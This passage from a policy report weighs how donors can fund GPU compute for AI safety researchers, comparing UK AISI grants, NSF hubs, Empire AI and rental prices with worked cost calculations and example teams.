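AISI's promised second round did not open in the summer of 2026. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which named the first grantees, had said applications would reopen that summer, as had the government's press release. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes, but it hasn't given a reason for the change or a date for the next call.

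Its smaller Challenge Fund is a possible substitute. AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad, with compute available case by case. All the listed dates are from 2025, so a team should confirm that the fund is still open before applying.

AISI reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. It hasn't published how much of that was for compute, or how many GPU-hours and how much of the AWS offer the grantees used. At £2 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours. That is about 42,000 for each of 60 projects, and the total is nearly a third of the budget for AIRR's Open Access call.

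The true figure may be far lower. AWS offered "up to" £5 million, its prices may be higher than £2, and much of the funded research needs few GPUs. The first grantees work in fields such as mathematics, economics and learning theory. One project AISI highlighted, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Another, at Stanford, will test a new method of training models at "meaningful scale" and presumably needs much more compute. A donor who wants to know whether the fund relieves a GPU shortage could ask AISI for the value of the credits grantees have spent.

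### NSF's regional hubs

On 31 July 2026 NSF invited proposals for its State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, which will spend about $100 million on up to ten hubs. A group of universities will run each hub with partners from state government, business and philanthropy. NSF expects to give a typical hub between $4 million and $12 million over five years.

That NSF money pays for coordination, technical staff and training, but it cannot buy computing. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires each group to raise all the money for its machines or cloud services separately. At the 2024 price of $30,000 per H100, 256 GPUs would cost a hub's partners about $7.7 million, excluding networking, a building and electricity.

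A good argument for this division is that researchers often need help to use a supercomputer, and donors may be more willing to pay for a visible machine than for the staff who keep it running. But the arrangement favours states that already have wealthy universities and donors. NSF wants hubs to serve small institutions and community colleges, but a state where nobody can afford the machines won't get a hub.

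The programme is unlikely to help safety researchers soon. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, and the next is a year later. The programme's stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and its goals don't mention AI safety. Each hub will set its own rules for sharing time among its members. A safety non-profit that wants access would be wise to approach its local group while the members are still negotiating, since joining may be harder once they have agreed how to divide the time.

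NSF says NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Dell, the Secunda Innovation Fund and others intend to support the hubs. It doesn't say how much they have promised.

### Empire AI

New York tried something similar in 2024, when it launched Empire AI, the academic cluster discussed earlier, with universities and philanthropic partners. CNYBJ, a regional business newspaper, reported an original budget of more than $400 million. The state was to provide $250 million for construction and equipment, and its public university system another $25 million over ten years. The founding institutions and private partners, including the Simons Foundation, promised more than $125 million. The total has since grown to $500 million.

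So far, the donors may have helped mainly by getting researchers a machine sooner. A gift from the Simons Foundation paid for the first machine, Alpha, which opened to researchers in October 2024, about six months after the state passed its budget. Without it, researchers would have had to wait at least until the second machine, Beta, came fully online in August 2026. The permanent computing centre is taking much longer. Officials broke ground in November 2026, and UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the expected opening date.

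HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) counted more than 500 researchers and 130 projects using Alpha at ten institutions by December 2025. These figures show demand for the machine, but not what the researchers would have done without it.

Free computing didn't remove the need for other grants. In September 2026 the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offered $6 million for two-year research programmes connected to the cluster. A foundation that helps to buy a supercomputer may also have to pay for the research.

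Empire AI isn't a safety programme. The projects that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, praised at the groundbreaking were on lung cancer, weather and speech therapy. But safety researchers at member institutions may benefit more from it in future. Donors led by Tom Secunda, who also chairs Empire AI's board, gave $30 million for a new centre at Binghamton University, and the state university system added $25 million. The centre will work with Empire AI, and the governor's announcement, *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, describes the centre's subject as the safety, security and transparency of AI. Researchers outside the member institutions will probably need a collaborator at one, because the consortium built the machines for its members.

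### What pooling gains

The Alignment Project's clearest advantage over a general call for supercomputer time is its reviewers. A proposal about deceptive language models doesn't have to compete with fusion research or show that it will help the NHS. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and gave each of those teams an expert to help improve its plan. Outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded.

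A pooled scheme lets a donor without technical staff find good projects with little effort. OpenAI's grant, for instance, went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. But at most 7.5% of applicants got money, so most of them put work into proposals that weren't funded. A team that needs only a few thousand GPU-hours has a much better chance with NAIRR, where it can assume roughly even odds.

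Wider eligibility also has limits in practice. Applications came from 42 countries, but the successful projects came from eight. That may reflect where experienced researchers work, and AISI warned that applicants without a record of relevant research were less likely to win. Still, eligibility is not a strong sign that a promising team in a country with little AI research will get funding.

Commercial hardware is the most practical benefit for people whose code already works. Most AI software runs on ordinary cloud machines without the changes that Isambard-AI or Zenith can require, and an interpretability researcher can rent a machine for just a morning to test an idea. Each GPU-hour costs more than on a machine the government already owns, but the convenience can save researchers' time, which is also expensive.

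### AI companies as funders

Some of the fund's backers make the models that grantees may want to criticise. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection process. The claim is believable for the first round, because applications closed five months before OpenAI joined. In a later round it would be less reassuring, because AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria.

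AISI has other safeguards. It considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the expert who helps a team write its proposal doesn't sit on the final panel. These rules make it harder for a reviewer to favour a friend, but they do less to stop a company from steering its share of the money towards subjects it finds comfortable. Transformer noted that one member of the advisory board, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board. His expertise is an obvious reason to include him, and there is no evidence that he has affected any award.

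Open interference seems less likely than caution among applicants. A team that hopes for several years of funding may avoid proposing a hostile test of a backer's flagship model, and nobody outside the team would know. AISI could reduce this risk by publishing how much each company gives and which projects its money supports, or by pooling company contributions in a fund that only independent reviewers can allocate.

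Alignment Project grantees own what they produce, but they give the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, and AISI decides any limits on publication case by case. Most academics would readily accept these terms, but a team studying weaknesses in a particular company's safeguards might first want to ask whether that company could obtain the team's unpublished methods.

### Government control and public spending

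Leaving the agenda to AISI has worked fairly well so far. Its priorities match safety donors' concerns much more closely than recent NAIRR or AIRR calls do, and its own alignment researchers help to choose and guide projects. But AISI also controls a guaranteed share of AIRR, so a pooled fund gives one government body even more say over what outside researchers can study. If every donor joined the pool, a good project that AISI disliked would have no other funder.

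The missing second round is a more immediate reason for donors to keep some money back. Researchers who planned to apply in the summer of 2026 could not, and a donor who had relied on AISI to support them would have needed another way to do so. A foundation that makes its own grants can, at least in principle, respond in weeks without waiting for a government to reopen a programme.

Private gifts may also replace public money instead of adding to it. Suppose a donor gives £1 million to a pooled fund, and the government then cuts its planned contribution by £600,000. Researchers gain only £400,000, and the other £600,000 in effect goes to the taxpayer.

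Nobody has shown that this happened with the Alignment Project, and it is hard to check without figures for each backer. In *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (WXXI News, 2026), Secunda said that there is "less money for academia" and that private donors and the state were stepping in. His comment suggests that philanthropy is filling part of a gap, though New York's contribution to Empire AI is large and donors' promises may have helped to secure it. NSF's hubs carry a greater risk, because the federal government has decided from the start that others will pay for the machines. Donors can protect themselves to some extent by making a gift conditional on a stated public contribution and releasing it in stages as the government pays its share.

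## Deciding what donors should pay for

When a safety team asks a donor for compute, the donor should first find out whether the team could get the same amount from a government in time. The team's employer and location determine which programmes it can use. Deadlines differ between projects, so the donor should ask for the latest date on which the compute would still be useful.

Suppose a team needs eight weeks to run experiments for a paper due on 1 May, so it has to start by 6 March. If it applies on 15 January, a Gateway award would probably arrive in time, but a full NAIRR request could take until 7 May.

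If no public programme could help the team, the donor only has to judge whether the research is worth its price. Otherwise, the donor also needs to estimate how much research the money would add and what the team would lose by waiting for public compute.

### The current price of a GPU-hour

An index of completed H100 rentals, which gives more weight to large rentals, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, across 36 listings. The two figures come from different data, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the discount for large customers, but a researcher who rents one GPU for a weekend should expect to pay closer to the advertised price. Some providers charge more. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its H100 price from $3.85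 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The calculations below use a price of $2.74 unless otherwise stated. Some earlier examples use $2, which is now rather low, and the British ones use £2, which is about $2.70.

Prices can change a lot during a grant. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By late November some prices were falling again. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese news story based on reporting by The Information, quotes an executive who saw multi-year rental prices for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips drop by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. A 30%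 fall would bring H100 rentals to about $1.92.

A donor should therefore use a price from the week of the decision. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US prices for the H100 and three newer GPUs, which subscribers could use as a reference.

### How many hours a donation adds

Let p be the price of a GPU-hour and d the displacement share, which is the fraction of donor-funded compute that public programmes would have supplied in time. Each dollar donors spend on compute then adds (1 − d)/p GPU-hours to the total available for research.

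At $2.74 an hour, a $10,000 grant buys about 3,650 GPU-hours. If d is 0.1, as it might be for a group of mostly ineligible teams, 3,285 of those hours are additional. If d is 0.8, only 730 are additional, and the donor pays $13.70 for each.

| Price per GPU-hour | Hours bought with $10,000 | Hours added if d = 0.1 | Hours added if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| $2.74 | 3,650 | 3,285 | 730 |
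| $3.53 | 2,833 | 2,550 | 567 |
| $4.50 | 2,222 | 2,000 | 444 |

Moving from the lowest price in the table to the highest reduces the hours added by a little over half, while moving from the low displacement share to the high one reduces them by more than three-quarters. A donor with limited time would therefore do better to find out which grantees could use public compute than to negotiate with cloud companies.

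The main argument for donors to pay for less compute is that their money is scarce and could fund researchers instead. The $27,400 that buys 10,000 GPU-hours would also pay a researcher on $120,000 a year for nearly three months. If the team could have had the hours for free, the donor has in effect given up that work.

A reasonable objection is that the public hours a funded team gives up aren't wasted. Public programmes are often oversubscribed, so those hours go to somebody else. But most of them would probably go to medicine, materials or some other science. If 3% of those hours reached safety researchers, the $10,000 grant at d = 0.8 would add about 820 safety hours instead of 730. A donor who cares about science in general should find the objection much more persuasive than one who cares only about safety.

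Donors can avoid most of the displacement with a conditional promise, in which the team applies for public compute and the donor buys the hours only if the application fails. If a team needs 10,000 GPU-hours and has an 80% chance of getting them for free, buying them at the start costs the donor $27,400, while the promise has an expected cost of $5,480.

A donor can also hold less in reserve than the total promised. A donor who made 20 promises would expect to pay out on four. Enough money for eight, about $219,000, would cover the payouts roughly 99% of the time if the results were independent. A programme closing or cancelling a round would affect several results at once, so a cautious donor would hold more.

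A team with a guaranteed fallback might write a careless application. A donor should be able to prevent this by asking to see the application before promising the fallback.

### What it costs to wait

A promise doesn't help a team that has nothing to do until the public programme makes its decision. A researcher on $120,000 a year costs $10,000 a month. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPU-hours cost $20,000, as much as paying that researcher for two months. If all work stopped during the wait, the donor would save money by buying the hours whenever the public award was more than two months away.

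Work rarely stops completely, because the researcher can write code or test the method on a small model. The longest wait worth accepting is:

wait in months = (p × GPU-hours) ÷ (monthly pay × share of work that stops)

The table gives the result for 10,000 GPU-hours and one researcher.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the hours | All work stops | Half stops | A quarter stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
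| $2.00 | $20,000 | 2.0 months | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| $2.74 | $27,400 | 2.7 months | 5.5 months | 11.0 months |
| $3.53 | $35,300 | 3.5 months | 7.1 months | 14.1 months |
| $4.50 | $45,000 | 4.5 months | 9.0 months | 18.0 months |

Gateway is worth the wait of about a month in every case here. A full NAIRR request can take 16 weeks, or about 3.7 months. At $2.74, that is too long if all work stops, but acceptable if half of it continues.

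The last column probably understates the cost of long waits, since most researchers run out of preparation to do. If a quarter of the work stops in the first month and all of it stops after that, a sixteen-week wait would cost about $29,400 in lost time, slightly more than the GPU-hours cost.

The size of the project matters even more. A sweep of adapter fine-tunes takes 400 GPU-hours, which cost about $1,100, or just over three days of the researcher's pay. The sparse autoencoder project takes 2,600 GPU-hours, which cost about $7,100, or three weeks' pay. Pretraining four models takes 100,000 GPU-hours, which cost $274,000, so even a team of four idle researchers could wait almost seven months before buying compute became cheaper than waiting. Donors should generally pay for compute for small projects right away and expect teams with large projects to try to get public compute first.

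The table also assumes that the application succeeds. If it has only a 50% chance of success, applying for 10,000 GPU-hours saves $13,700 on average, and a team that can't work at all in the meantime should wait no more than about 1.4 months.

A researcher's pay overstates the cost of lost time if the researcher has another good project to work on, and understates it if the results concern a model that its developer will soon replace. A donor who thinks a finding is urgent could reasonably double the monthly figure.

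### When donor-funded compute is also slow

A team with funding can't always get GPUs immediately. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out in early 2026, and its H100 price table shows no on-demand supply from February to April. The market had loosened by November. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews.

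Shared clusters also have queues and may be closed to most newcomers. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in an undated application form for its cluster that it wasn't accepting applications and that its limited capacity was mainly for professors.

Those who do get in can use the cluster only for safety projects that CAIS has approved in advance. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* warns that the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, though staff may raise a job's priority on request, and that reserving GPUs may be impossible in the weeks before a conference deadline. These are sensible rules for a busy machine, but they mean that a donor-funded cluster can be slow just when researchers most want to avoid a public queue.

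Coefficient Giving and Foresight Institute have offered compute within wider grant programmes. Calls for applications open and close, so an applicant should ask a funder what it pays for now and how long a decision takes.

Donor funding saves only the difference between the two waits. If a donor takes three months to approve a grant and NAIRR takes four, the donor's money saves one month. At $10,000 per researcher per month, saving that month is worth $27,400 only if the compute keeps at least three researchers busy.

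A donor who wants to be faster than government programs could keep a small fund for compute requests below, say, $5,000, and have one staff member decide on each within a week, without a panel. Some projects would fail, but a few thousand dollars is a modest loss compared with the time several reviewers would spend on each request.

### Do donors weaken the case for public programmes?

Some donors may worry that officials will feel less need to supply safety researchers with GPUs if charities already do. Economists call it crowding out when one funder's money causes another to give less, and crowding in when it attracts more money from others.

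The research mostly examines the opposite effect, that of public funding on private giving, and its results conflict. *Do funding sources complement or substitute?*, an article on cancer research, cites a finding by the economist Payne that each extra dollar of federal research funding raised private donations to US research universities by about 65 cents on average. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) used NSF's survey of universities' research spending and also found evidence of such crowding in, but the effect varied by field and between public and private universities.

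Charities seem to react differently. In a blog post, Blattman summarises a paper that found government grants to charities crowded out private giving by about 72%. Most of this happened because the charities put less effort into fundraising once they had the grant, rather than because donors felt they had already given through their taxes.

If these rates applied to a public award of 10,000 GPU-hours, worth $27,400, a university lab might attract another $17,800 in donations, while a charity might lose $19,700. Nobody has tested either rate on gifts of computer time, so these figures aren't forecasts. Computer time can't pay salaries, so a safety charity that wins an AIRR award still has to raise money for its staff and has less reason to stop fundraising than a charity that receives cash.

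The studies also share a weakness. Universities with strong researchers attract both government grants and private gifts, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* describes early research suggesting that federal grants made state and local governments spend more, and later work that attributed this result to the same kind of statistical problem.

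Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023) studied every private donation to a large public university from 1938 to 2012. They found that NSF research grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. Similarly, a public award might make it easier for a safety group to find new donors but lead existing ones to give less.

At the scale of most safety grants, donors' GPUs seem unlikely to discourage governments from buying more, though none of the evidence above tests this directly. A donor who paid for 100,000 GPU-hours would be adding about 0.2% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, which is probably too little to make a government cancel a supercomputer. The worry would be more serious if foundations built a cluster for a whole country's researchers, because officials could then cite it as a reason not to buy more GPUs themselves.

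A smaller version of the problem is more likely. Programmes judge demand partly from the applications they receive, so if donors pay for every safety project straight away, safety researchers stop applying, and the next call may leave even less room for safety research. Conditional promises help here too, because the team applies whether or not it ends up needing the donor.

*Government and charity funding of cancer research* sets out two theories of how government decisions can influence donors. Donors who care about the cause may give more when they learn of a government funding cut. Donors who are unsure what society needs may take the cut as a sign that the cause matters less, and give less too. NAIRR's removal of the word "safety" from its focus areas could produce either reaction. A safety donor who already has reasons to think the field is important should treat the removal as the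 loss of another supporter, not as expert advice about the risks.

### Teams and topics that governments leave out

The case for donor-funded compute is strongest for good projects that no public programme will accept. Some teams are ineligible, including independent researchers and British charities that want to do fundamental research. Others work on subjects that have low priority in current calls, such as the long-term risk of losing control of AI. For these projects d is close to zero, and nearly every hour a donor buys is additional.

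Independence is another reason for donors to pay for compute. A researcher who wants to examine a government's own use of AI may not want to depend on that government for GPUs. A team planning a critical test of a company's model has a similar problem with NAIRR, because companies that supply resources may see the team's proposal.

Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023) argue that donors make American researchers more innovative and more willing to take risks than they would be with only government and business money. By their count, donors gave $21.5 billion for research at universities and non-profits in 2021, about 42% as much as the federal government did.

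Their argument depends partly on having many donors with different tastes. AI safety has far fewer large funders, and they often share ideas and advisers. A project that none of them likes may be no better off than one a government rejects. Donors who value independence should therefore fund some compute regardless of their own research priorities, perhaps by letting outside reviewers award it.

Donors also can't match the amount governments spend. Hujber, writing about a Science Philanthropy Alliance report, puts federal support for research at universities and non-profits at $58.6 billion in 2023 and concludes that philanthropy can't replace it. Donors probably can't replace government support for large pretraining projects either. A donor with $1 million could pay for fewer than four studies of 100,000 GPU-hours each, or for more than 900 adapter sweeps.

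### Comparing the ways to fill a gap

Donors often have better options than buying GPU-hours. The table compares several ways to spend $1,000 to get safety researchers more GPU-hours. The costs and probabilities are invented, except for the rental price and the figures from the UK programmes.

| Option | Assumptions | GPU-hours gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy hours, d = 0.1 | $2.74 per GPU-hour | 328 |
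| Buy hours, d = 0.8 | $2.74 per GPU-hour | 73 |
| Buy hours only if applications fail | $2.74 per GPU-hour | 365 |
| Help with an application | $3,000 raises the chance of winning 10,000 GPU-hours by 20 percentage points | 667 |
| Port code to a public machine | Two weeks of an engineer on $150,000 a year saves three weeks of a Gateway award | 400 |
| Matching money | £8,571 lets a non-profit accept 10,000 GPU-hours that it would otherwise have to refuse | 870 |
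| Advocacy for a safety quota | $100,000 buys a 10% chance of one more percentage point of an 8-million-hour call | 80 |

**Help with applications.** A simple way to value this is:

GPU-hours per dollar = hours won × chance of success ÷ cost of help

A donor who pays for help with a compute application should count only the increase in the chance of success, because the team might have won the award without help. If $3,000 of help raises the chance of winning 10,000 GPU-hours from 40% to 50%, it yields an expected 0.33 GPU-hours per dollar, slightly less than the 0.36 from buying hours. Crediting the help with the full 50% chance would overstate the yield as 1.67.

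At this price, help with an application for 10,000 GPU-hours is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of success by at least 11 percentage points. The threshold is 42 points for 2,600 GPU-hours and about one point for 100,000. Donors should therefore concentrate on large applications, or pay one person to help many small teams with common tasks such as timing runs and estimating storage. That person can't make an ineligible team eligible or do much to improve a team's odds in a lottery.

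**Bridging credits** are cloud credits that keep a team working until its award begins. A team that follows a NAIRR start-up project with a full request may have a gap of about five weeks between the two. Renting one GPU for that time costs $2,300, while five idle weeks for the researcher cost $11,500. The donor can stop paying when the award arrives, and any hours the team uses in the meantime reduce what it needs later. Bridging credits are probably the best use of a small compute grant for an eligible team.

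**API credits.** AIRR doesn't supply these, so donors who buy them for a British team rarely displace anything the government would have provided. Donors should avoid buying too many in advance. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices plunged, and attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-month credit budget may therefore go further if the donor releases it in two or three batches. Prices may fall more slowly for the newest models, which are often the ones safety researchers most need to test.

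Paying an engineer to adapt one team's software for Isambard-AI or Zenith saves only slightly more than it costs. The engineer costs about $5,800, and saving three weeks of a Gateway award preserves about 2,300 GPU-hours, worth $6,300. The case for paying is much stronger if the engineer publishes the adapted code and other teams use it. For example, a donor could fund versions of the main interpretability tools that work on AMD chips, which might help every safety team that wants to use Zenith.

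Public machines delete a project's data when the project ends, but a donor can pay to store the data worth keeping. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 8.2 TB of activations in the sparse autoencoder example would cost about $2,000 a year, which is a lot for data the team can recompute and may never need again. Donors should pay to store trained models and autoencoders first, because they take far less space and other researchers can build on them.

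A donor can provide matching money by covering the other costs that a non-profit needs under the UK subsidy rule. The return is excellent if the non-profit lacks that money, but the grant brings no further subsidy if its staff costs are already high enough to meet the rule. The donor should ask to see the calculation of these costs first.

**Advocacy for a safety quota.** A quota would reserve part of each public call for safety research. One percentage point of a call the size of Open Access is 80,000 GPU-hours, worth about $219,000. A $100,000 campaign for a quota of that size would need a 46% chance of success to pay for itself in one round, or about 9% if the quota lasted for five rounds.

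Quotas have disadvantages that this sum leaves out. Officials would have to define safety research, and might choose a definition that covers work on reliable medical software but not work on deceptive models. They might also treat the quota as a maximum. It may be easier to persuade governments to change their eligibility rules, for instance to let charities do fundamental research on AIRR. Governments would not have to reserve any capacity for this, and each team would still have to compete on merit.

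### A US university lab

Suppose a lab at an American university wants 10,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune large open-weight models, plus some API credits for comparison. It can apply to both NAIRR and ACCESS. Assume NAIRR has a 50% chance of approving the request and ACCESS has a 60% chance, though the 60% is a guess. If the two decisions are independent, the lab has an 80% chance of getting at least one award, so the donor can set d at 0.8.

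Buying all the hours immediately would cost $27,400 and add only 2,000 GPU-hours on average. The donor should instead ask the lab to apply to both programmes, pay $2,300 for one GPU for five weeks, and promise to buy the remaining 9,160 GPU-hours if both applications fail. This would cost about $7,300 on average.

If the decision takes the full 16 weeks and a quarter of one researcher's work stops while the lab waits, the delay adds $9,200 and brings the total to $16,500, still well below $27,400. If the researcher had no other work, the delay would cost $36,900 and the donor should buy the hours. Most university labs have other projects and some campus GPUs, so waiting is usually better for them.

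The lab should include the API credits in its NAIRR request, because San Diego State University tells its researchers that awards can combine computing time, API credits and cloud credits. But if a study might embarrass one of the companies supplying the credits, a donor should pay for it directly.

### A small UK non-profit

Now take a three-person non-profit in London that wants to run the sparse autoencoder project, at 2,600 GPU-hours. Buying them would cost $7,100.

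The donor should first ask how the team would describe its research. If the work is fundamental, the rules probably exclude it from Gateway unless a university leads the project, so d is close to zero and the donor should pay. If it is a feasibility study for a practical tool, the team can apply and might start in about a month.

In the second case, the donor could pay for 500 GPU-hours now, enough to run one GPU for three weeks, and promise to pay for the other 2,100 if the application fails. If the application has an even chance of success, the expected cost is about $4,200, which is $2,900 less than buying everything. But if the application takes three days of a researcher's time, which costs about $1,400, the saving falls by half.

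For a project this small, it isn't worth pressing a reluctant team to apply for a Gateway award. A better reason to apply is that a first award gives the team experience that may help it win a much larger one later. A team that doesn't plan to seek a larger award should probably take the donor's money and get on with the research.

If the team wins an award, the donor should keep funding salary costs, because the team may need them to satisfy the subsidy rule.

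### An independent researcher elsewhere

The last applicant lives in Kenya on a personal grant and wants 400 GPU-hours for a sweep of adapter fine-tunes. She has no employer, so she is ineligible for NAIRR, ACCESS and AIRR. She can't use the CAIS cluster without a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Unless a programme in her country could supply the hours, d is zero.

She will be renting GPUs one or two at a time, so the donor should use the advertised price. At $3.53, the project costs about $1,400, and at Nebius's new rate it would cost $1,800. Even if she lives on $30,000 a year, $1,400 is 17 days of her income, so spending three weeks looking for a host institution would cost more than that.

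The donor should approve this quickly and pay in advance, since she may not be able to put $1,400 on a credit card and wait to be reimbursed. The donor could also buy cloud credits in her name, if the cloud company accepts customers in her country. Adding 20% (less than $300) for failed runs beyond her estimate would save her from having to apply again over a small overspend.

A larger project would change the advice. If she wanted 100,000 GPU-hours to pretrain models, they would cost $274,000 at $2.74 each, more than nine years of her income. It would then be worth paying for her to spend several months with a university group in Britain or the United States that could lead an application and run the experiments with her. She might still be unable to get an account on the machine, so the group would need someone with the time and skill to run her code.
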